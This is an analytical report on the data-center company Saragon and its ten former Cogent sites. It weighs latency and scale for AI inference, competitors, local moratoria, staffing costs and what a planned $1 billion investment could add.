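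A robot that corrects its movements 100 times a second has 10 milliseconds for each correction, which is too little time to use a server 1,000 kilometers away but in theory enough to use one across town. Designers still have good reason to run fast control on the robot itself, because it has to keep its balance when the connection drops, while slower planning can run farther away.

*Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (2026) reports that a model running on a local GPU produced its first token in 28 milliseconds, compared with a target of 285 milliseconds for a model in the cloud. Distance explains only part of the difference, because the cloud figure was not measured and the cloud model had 675 billion parameters, while the local one had 14 billion.

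Content delivery networks are the usual precedent for spreading computing across many cities. They keep copies of films, web pages and software updates near users, so that a popular film doesn't have to cross the country for each viewer. AI replies are mostly different for every user, so there is much less to copy. Text replies also use very little data. At 100 tokens a second, a model produces about 400 bytes a second, while a high-definition film needs more than 600,000. Moving the model closer to users would therefore save hardly any network capacity unless it was producing video.

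### Agents and the location of their tools

An agent does a task by repeatedly calling a model and acting on its output, for example by searching a database or running code. Each call adds a little delay, and the total depends on which systems the agent has to reach.

Suppose an agent needs 200 steps to finish a job. If its software runs in the user's office and the model is 1,000 kilometers away, distance adds 14 milliseconds to each step, or 2.8 seconds in all. If the model takes 2.27 seconds to begin each answer, those waits would add up to more than seven and a half minutes.

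Each step might also involve ten database queries, one after another. If the agent's software sits beside the model and the database is 1,000 kilometers away, 2,000 queries at 15 milliseconds each take 30 seconds. If the database is on the opposite coast, they take two minutes. If it is in the same building, they might take about a second. In this example, putting the database beside the model saves ten times as much time as putting the model beside the user.

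Distance will matter more as models get faster. At 300 tokens a second, the speed in CoreWeave's Vera Rubin test, a step of 100 tokens takes a third of a second, and 14 milliseconds of network delay adds about 4% to that time. A trading firm might pay to avoid the delay, but most businesses would probably rather have a cheaper model.

Agents also need a lot of ordinary computing power. They often run code in a sandbox, an environment isolated so that mistakes can't damage anything else. Sandboxes run on CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in every server. Gayton (2026), in *Nvidia and CoreWeave rethink agentic AI infrastructure*, describes the two companies' efforts to meet this demand. CPU servers are generally easier to cool than the densest AI cabinets, so they could be good business for a building without liquid cooling. Saragon's best prospects may be companies that already keep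 their data in one of its buildings, or nearby, and want to run a model close to that data.

### The advantages of a large site

A site that serves only one city is busy when that city is awake. A site that serves the whole country can spread its work over several time zones, and one that also takes customers abroad or overnight batch jobs can stay busy around the clock. Idle time is expensive because the chips cost several times as much as the building. Running them at 40% of capacity instead of 80% doubles the hardware cost of each token.

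Larger sites can also process more requests together, which lowers the cost of each one. A company that offers ten large models has to keep at least one copy of each at every site that serves them. That takes ten sets of chips in one national data center but 100 across ten cities, and many of those 100 will be idle.

Amazon's choices are consistent with this. Martin and Dogar report that Amazon offered AI models in 30 regions but Claude Opus 4.1, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, in only three. The smaller Haiku was available in many more.

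*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) notes that large models now need several chips even for inference. The chips exchange frequent small messages, so they have to be close together. This requirement is a serious problem for a cabinet at the foot of a cell tower, but less so for Saragon, whose average site can power several 72-GPU cabinets.

Saragon's tenants can't get around the size limit by using the ten buildings as one computer. *DeServe* reports that throughput fell by 58% when standard software ran a model split between machines on opposite coasts. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025) puts the time to send one intermediate result between two distant clusters at about 0.12 seconds. If every token had to wait for one such transfer, a user would get at most eight tokens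 a second.

### What smaller city sites can offer

The scarcity of power and permission to build may be a better argument for the ten sites than latency. Data Center Dynamics reported that Loudoun County's board voted in September 2026 to pause new data center applications. By early November, voters or officials elsewhere in the country had approved local moratoria and restrictions. Saragon's Elkridge site has almost no latency advantage over Loudoun, but it already has a building and a grid connection. Bhandari told Reuters that new supply in the ten sites' markets was "severely constrained".

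That argument holds even if distance makes no difference. A tenant that can run inference anywhere will go wherever it can get power at a reasonable price, which could be Atlanta as easily as rural Texas. But Saragon would then have to compete with every other building that has power available, and couldn't count on a premium for being close to users.

Some customers need to keep their data in a particular place. *Enterprise AI infrastructure moves beyond GPUs* (Nashawaty, 2026) lists data sovereignty, meaning control over where data is stored and whose laws apply to it, among the concerns shaping companies' AI spending. A rule that data must stay in the United States gives Saragon no advantage over a campus in Kentucky, so a more likely customer is a hospital or bank that wants its own locked room within driving distance.

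Better small models would make local inference easier, since they need fewer chips and less cooling. Khatib and colleagues asked several models 1,531 multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o, running in the cloud, did best, with about 80% correct. The models small enough for local hardware did worse, but all of them had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and newer small models are considerably better. Good enough small models could also be a problem for Saragon, because customers can run them on a laptop or on a server in their own office, which is even closer than a Saragon data center.

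A small site might also help a larger one. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and a large model checks them all at once, which is faster than having the large model generate them one by one. Martin and Dogar moved some of the prediction to a second data center. Between sites on the US east coast, this shifted half of the small model's work to the second site and slightly reduced the total time. The benefit shrinks as the distance grows. This is a promising use for spare GPUs, but the small model does little of the computing, so it won't fill many data centers.

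Schaeffer expects inference to be more distributed than training and to run more over the public internet, according to MarketBeat. Companies that train models prefer to rent wavelengths because the delay on them is predictable, which helps keep GPUs busy. Cogent sells both wavelengths and internet access, so it stands to gain either way. His view supports I Squared's case for spreading inference across more sites, but gives little support to the idea that those sites need to be near users. Delays on the public internet vary with traffic and routing, and a customer who can tolerate that variation can probably tolerate another 14 milliseconds.

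### What buyers are doing

The largest recent contract for distributed computing is between Anthropic and Akamai, which built one of the first content delivery networks. In September 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend $11.6 billion over seven years, with an option to add $9 billion, according to *Akamai shares jump more than 20% on $11.6B Anthropic computing deal* (Riley, 2026). Akamai will supply the capacity from a network with thousands of locations and expects to spend about $5.5 billion on equipment and other capital costs.

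Anthropic's $11.6 billion contract with Akamai is probably weaker support for Bhandari than it first appears. The Next Web said the appeal of an earlier, smaller contract between the two companies was the ability to run inference close to users, but the larger one is for CPU workloads. Large models like Claude normally run on GPUs or similar chips, so Anthropic is more likely to be buying capacity for the tools and sandboxes its agents use. It may also care less about Akamai's many locations than about getting a lot of CPUs quickly.

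Akamai also sells distributed inference. In March 2026 it announced that it was buying thousands of NVIDIA GPUs, which Akamai (2026) said would reduce the delays and data-transfer problems of centralized sites. Its software routes requests among small local sites, regional sites and large central ones, across a network of 4,400 edge locations. A few thousand GPUs spread evenly would come to about one per location, so most locations presumably have none. One customer with a four-year, $200 million contract will use a cluster of several thousand GPUs in a single data center, along with some of Akamai's distributed services.

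Cerebras, which makes unusually large AI chips, took an intermediate approach, with six data centers for inference. Data Center Frontier's *Cerebras Unveils Six Data Centers to Meet Accelerating Demand for AI Inference* interprets this as part of a trend toward regional sites. Even with six sites, many users are still hundreds of kilometers from the nearest one.

The closest match to I Squared's plan is Vector Core Compute, which Vista and another investment firm, Cambium Capital, launched in June 2026. Vector Core began in Los Angeles and was developing sites in Chicago, Seattle and Phoenix, with plans for more than 50 American metropolitan areas. In its launch notice, the company contrasts this approach with concentrating capacity in "a handful of remote mega-sites". Three of its first four cities are also Saragon markets.

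For inference, Vector Core uses NVIDIA GPUs to process the customer's prompt, SambaNova chips to generate the reply, and Intel CPUs to coordinate the work and run tools. Vector Core has committed $3.5 billion to SambaNova's computing equipment. That would be $70 million per city if spread over 50 cities, about half of what it might cost to fill an average Saragon building with AI hardware. Vector Core therefore seems to be planning sites of roughly Saragon's size or smaller.

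But only the Los Angeles site was running at launch. The commitment also isn't quite independent evidence for the technology, because Vista and Cambium had both invested in SambaNova a few months earlier. Together AI's decision to become the first customer is better evidence, although the company said it wanted more capacity and didn't mention being closer to users.

Riley also reports that Anthropic has leased about 401 megawatts at a single campus in Hawesville, Kentucky, for 20 years. That is more than seven times the inbound power of all ten Saragon sites. The campus owner expects about $19 billion in revenue, or $2.4 million per megawatt per year, which is almost exactly CBRE's average asking rent for the largest data center markets. The lease probably includes rent increases, so the early years may be cheaper, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have demanded a large discount for the rural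 location. Hawesville is less than 200 kilometers from Nashville, so if Anthropic uses the campus for inference, a rival in Saragon's Nashville building could reach local users about 2 milliseconds sooner.

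## Saragon and the commitment of up to $1 billion

I Squared chose to build a platform rather than rent out the ten buildings and buy nothing else, because investors usually pay more for a growing company with managers and tenants than for a collection of half-empty buildings.

An infrastructure investor typically buys a first group of assets, hires a management team, pays for improvements and then adds more assets. After some years it sells the company, or has the company borrow against its rents and pay part of the loan to its owner. Funds like the one that bought the Cogent sites normally return investors' money after about ten years, so I Squared will probably want to sell Saragon in the 2030s.

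### I Squared's other data center companies

I Squared may sell BDx, its data center company in Asia. In February 2026 it was in early talks with advisers about options including a sale, and might have sought a valuation of about $2 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *I Squared Said to Weigh Sale of $2 Billion Data Center Firm* (2026).

On September 22, BDx announced that it had started building a 640-megawatt AI campus in West Java, Indonesia. Eight days later, the provincial governor ordered work to stop because the project lacked an environmental assessment and a building approval (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore's BDx AI sticks to 2027 target after Indonesia halts work*). The governor said that in July he had warned those involved not to build before the approvals were granted. BDx still aimed to open the first phase in early 2027. In mid-October, the national Industry Ministry objected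 to the halt, warning that conflicting national and regional policies could discourage investment (Juwita, 2026, *Data center project should not be halted amid policy rift*).

The campus could make BDx much larger, but even at half of JLL's average building cost for 2026, building 640 megawatts would cost $3.6 billion, well above the valuation I Squared had in mind for the whole company. I Squared therefore has a reason to bring in a richer owner now, though a buyer may offer less because of the missing approvals.

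Elea, in Brazil, is at an earlier stage. It has nine connected campuses and is developing Rio AI City, a planned 3-gigawatt complex in Rio de Janeiro, according to *Elea Data Centers acquisition by I Squared Capital*, a notice from Elea's law firm, Davis Polk. TeleSíntese's *I Squared inicia aporte de US$ 550 milhões na Elea* (2026) reports that I Squared began investing $550 million in Elea and the Rio project in June 2026. Elea hopes the complex will help make Rio the world's tenth-largest data center hub by 2032, according to ABC Color's *Elea invertirá 550 millones de dólares* (2026).

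At JLL's average cost, $550 million would pay for about 49 megawatts, less than 2% of the planned 3 gigawatts. Elea will need much more money from tenants, lenders or other investors, and it also has other projects to pay for. Later in June, it announced an AI data center in the Amazon region with the power company Axia Energia as its partner (*Elea Announces the Amazon Region's First AI Data Center With Power Infrastructure*, 2026).

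### Saragon's managers and staff

Steve Orlando, Saragon's chief executive, spent nearly six years running Seaborn Networks, which operates an undersea cable between Brazil and the United States. That experience in network capacity is useful for a company that promises good connections, but it is a different business from finding customers for data centers.

Kevin Dalton, the president, has spent more than 30 years developing data centers. His last job was at Cumulus Data, a division of the power company Talen Energy. Data Center Dynamics' profile page *Kevin Dalton* credits him with 1,000 megawatts across more than 75 data centers and $10 billion in capital spending. That averages about 13 megawatts per site, more than twice the size of Saragon's sites. The profile also describes him as an adviser to I Squared on a new American data center platform, so I Squared had probably recruited him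 before it launched Saragon.

Because no staff came with the buildings, Saragon has to hire almost everyone. It expects to have 160 to 180 employees by the end of 2027, including 50 to 60 at its Phoenix headquarters, according to Phoenix Business Journal. That leaves about a dozen for each of the other nine sites. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes about ten employees, allowing for holidays and sick leave, so the planned workforce would be enough for the existing sites but leave few people for new ones.

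This staff will be expensive for such a small portfolio. At an illustrative $150,000 per employee, including benefits, 170 people would cost about $25 million a year. The sites cost Cogent $7 million to run, which would bring the total to $32 million. To cover those costs, Saragon would have to lease 37% of its critical load at CBRE's average asking rent. To earn a 10% return on the purchase price as well, it would have to lease nearly two-thirds, compared with one-third without the new staff.

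The table below shows what the company might be worth at different levels of occupancy. It assumes a buyer would pay 15 times annual profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, a multiple chosen only for illustration.

| Critical load leased | Annual rent | Annual profit | Value at 15 times profit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | $43 million | $11 million | about $170 million |
| 75% | $65 million | $33 million | about $490 million |
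| 100% | $87 million | $55 million | about $820 million |

I Squared paid $225 million and might have to spend another $100 million to $174 million to prepare all ten sites for dense AI hardware. It would lose money at half occupancy even without that work, but could roughly double its money if it filled the buildings. Because most costs are fixed, Saragon's value depends heavily on how quickly it can sign leases.

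The estimate could be too high or too low, since rents may be lower in the smaller markets and some of the staff may work on future sites rather than the first ten.

### Three kinds of colocation

Besides retail and wholesale colocation, Saragon offers what it calls enterprise colocation, for companies' essential systems. A wholesale customer could take an entire building with one contract, but its departure would leave the building empty. Small customers are individually less risky but take much more work to find. If each cabinet drew 5 kilowatts, for example, an average site would need 740 cabinets to use its 3.7 megawatts.

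Orlando sees broader demand than I Squared's emphasis on AI suggests. In the launch announcement he called AI inference "the newest driver" and also named content delivery, companies' own essential systems and hybrid cloud, in which a company runs some software on its own computers and the rest at a cloud provider. Saragon could serve many of the non-AI customers before it installs liquid cooling, and they would give it some income if inference stays in large remote campuses.

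But Cogent was already selling ordinary colocation and had filled little of the space. Saragon may do better because it has no reason to keep rooms empty for a buyer and no other business to distract it. It also has far higher staff costs, so it can't afford to leave the buildings as empty as Cogent did.

### The market below 15 megawatts

Orlando told Phoenix Business Journal that sites with less than about 15 megawatts are "an uncovered market". The largest developers do generally prefer bigger sites because they cost less per megawatt. But several other companies already operate or plan small data centers, some of them in Saragon's cities.

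Centersquare, the Brookfield company that bought ten data centers in 2025, has a site in Nashville. It is an established colocation business and probably has many more paying customers than Saragon. It competes with Saragon but might also want to buy Saragon's buildings one day.

Element Critical began more like Saragon. The investment company Safanad and three partners launched it around two data centers in Houston and Austin, according to King & Spalding (2025), Safanad's law firm. They plan to expand into other leading American markets and serve technology, finance, healthcare and energy companies. One of the partners is the energy trader Mercuria, whose knowledge of power markets could help Element Critical buy electricity cheaply. Saragon started with ten sites, but Element Critical's two were already enterprise data centers and may need less work.

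Vector Core Compute, which overlaps with Saragon in three cities, supplies both AI hardware and the space to house it. A customer that wants to run a model without buying its own chips could go directly to Vector Core, while Saragon would first need a tenant to install the machines. Companies like Vector Core could therefore become Saragon's customers if they prefer renting buildings to developing them.

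Cogent also remains in the market, mostly with much smaller sites. Its 14 remaining large sites are former Sprint buildings much like Saragon's, so whoever buys them may need to charge similar rents.

"Uncovered" is therefore too strong a word. Saragon's advantage is that it bought working power connections cheaply, which should let it charge less than a company that has to build small data centers from scratch. Competitors can copy this wherever they find another old building with a good power supply.

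### How scarce new supply is

In May, Bhandari described new supply in the ten sites' markets as "severely constrained". The August launch announcement, *$1B Capital Commitment Launches Phoenix-Based Data Center Firm*, softened this to "increasingly constrained" and gave no vacancy rates, rents or waiting times for grid connections in any of the nine markets.

The evidence for the claim is strongest for Atlanta, Chicago and Phoenix. These cities are among the large markets CBRE tracks, which had an average vacancy rate of only 1.4% at the end of 2025. The rate in each city may differ, but the average suggests that companies looking for space there had few choices.

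Phoenix also has a lot of construction, including the projects in Mesa and Goodyear, but capacity can still be scarce if demand grows faster. The strongest argument for Saragon's choice of market is probably that large developers tend to lease whole buildings to a few big tenants, so a hospital looking for 200 kilowatts may find nothing suitable in a 200-megawatt campus.

The case is weaker elsewhere. High building costs limit new supply in Los Angeles, but building is cheap in Houston, and Element Critical is already looking for tenants there. Stockton, Kansas City, Nashville and Baltimore are smaller markets, where a lack of construction could mean that developers see little demand. An investor would want to know how much space is vacant and how long a new customer has to wait for power before relying on scarcity there.

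The long waits for transformers and generators do support the claim in all nine markets, although Saragon will face the same waits if it wants to expand.

### Local limits on data centers

Voters in 13 states faced at least 50 local ballot measures on data centers in 2026. By November 4 they had decided 47, 46 of them in favor of tighter controls, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). People objected to data centers' use of power and water, their noise and the cost of new infrastructure.

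These votes took place mostly in small and rural communities, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Data Center Ballot Measures Pass by Wide Margins in Dozens of Communities*. Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026) reports that Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures on the November 3 ballot and Illinois had seven. Some of the Illinois measures were advisory and did not change the law.

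Existing owners gain most from a complete ban on new data centers. Route Fifty's *Data center moratoriums gain ground in states and cities* (2026) reports that Monterey Park, a city near Los Angeles, adopted one by popular vote earlier that year. Temporary pauses can have a similar effect for a few months. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reports that almost 40 local governments in Georgia have approved a pause and at least ten places in Illinois have proposed one. If enough of these places are near Atlanta and Chicago, the pauses could make Saragon's buildings there more valuable.

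Many rules apply only to large data centers, and those do much less to protect Saragon from competitors. Four Ohio cities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, so a competitor could still build a 10-megawatt site in any of them. Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium on "mega data centers" in November. Such rules may even increase competition in Saragon's part of the market by encouraging developers to build smaller sites.

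Proposed state moratoria differ just as much. The Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* lists thresholds of 100 megawatts in Oklahoma, Minnesota, Vermont and Wisconsin, 20 in New York, 5 in South Carolina and 1 in Virginia. At 5.3 megawatts, a new site of Saragon's average size would be exempt in all of these states except South Carolina and Virginia. Most of the proposals cover only new construction, but Wisconsin's would prohibit data centers from operating until they met certain conditions.

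Some restrictions would also hurt the owner of an existing building. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium until June 30, 2027, and it covers applications to expand data centers as well as build them. A similar rule in one of Saragon's cities could stop the company from adding capacity there. Memphis adopted a 135-day pause in October, citing concerns that included noise, backup generators and cooling equipment. Saragon may have to install large outdoor coolers for AI hardware, and neighbors who have lived beside a quiet telephone building for decades might object.

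The restrictions probably help Saragon modestly on balance. A developer that can't build a 500-megawatt campus in rural Ohio can't replace it with a 5-megawatt building in Nashville. Saragon would benefit indirectly if a wider shortage raised rents or persuaded tenants to divide their computing among more sites. It would benefit more directly from bans on small data centers in its own cities.

### What $1 billion could add

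The commitment may or may not include the $225 million purchase price, so the table below shows how much critical IT load Saragon could add with $775 million or with $1 billion. It uses the prices and building costs already discussed and assumes that I Squared spends all the money on one way of adding capacity.

| Way of adding capacity | Cost per megawatt | With $775 million | With $1 billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
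| Buy at the price of the ten sites | $6.1 million | 127 MW | 164 MW |
| Buy and refit for dense hardware | $8.8–10.8 million | 72–88 MW | 93–114 MW |
| Build at the lowest surveyed cost | $8.9 million | 87 MW | 112 MW |
| Build at JLL's average cost | $11.3 million | 69 MW | 88 MW |
| Build for dense hardware | $14–16 million | 48–55 MW | 63–71 MW |

Saragon starts with about 37 megawatts of critical load. The most expensive option would more than double that, and the cheapest would more than quadruple it, but I Squared may not find many more sites at the cheapest price. At the average price Centersquare paid for its ten data centers, the remaining $775 million would buy only seven.

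I Squared would also have to pay for work on the buildings it already has. After refitting all ten for dense hardware, it could use the rest of the $775 million to buy and refit another 56 to 77 megawatts, bringing Saragon's total to 93 to 114 megawatts.

Cogent's 14 remaining large sites would be an obvious next purchase. At the same price per megawatt, I Squared could buy all 14, refit all 24 sites and have at least $175 million of the $775 million left. It would already know the buildings' history and their usual faults. But Cogent has been holding out for higher prices, and had preliminary agreements to sell four of the 14 by November.

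Saragon could grow further by borrowing. If lenders matched I Squared's money, the amounts in the table would double. Lenders would probably want signed leases first, since empty data centers produce no rent to pay the interest. Even with that much debt, Saragon could buy at most 328 megawatts at the original price, about half of what BDx plans for its single campus in West Java.

Saragon says its growth will come partly from "customer led expansion", which suggests that it will wait for a tenant before paying for some of the work. This reduces the risk of building something nobody wants, but some customers will have to wait for construction, and quick access to power is one of the main reasons to choose an existing building.

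Saragon had apparently not announced a customer, an expansion or another acquisition by early December 2026. In September, Phoenix Business Journal wrote that the company had "begun acquiring" data centers across the country, but it described only the purchase of the original ten. Four months is a short time to negotiate a large lease, and Saragon may have signed customers without naming them, since many tenants prefer to keep their locations private.
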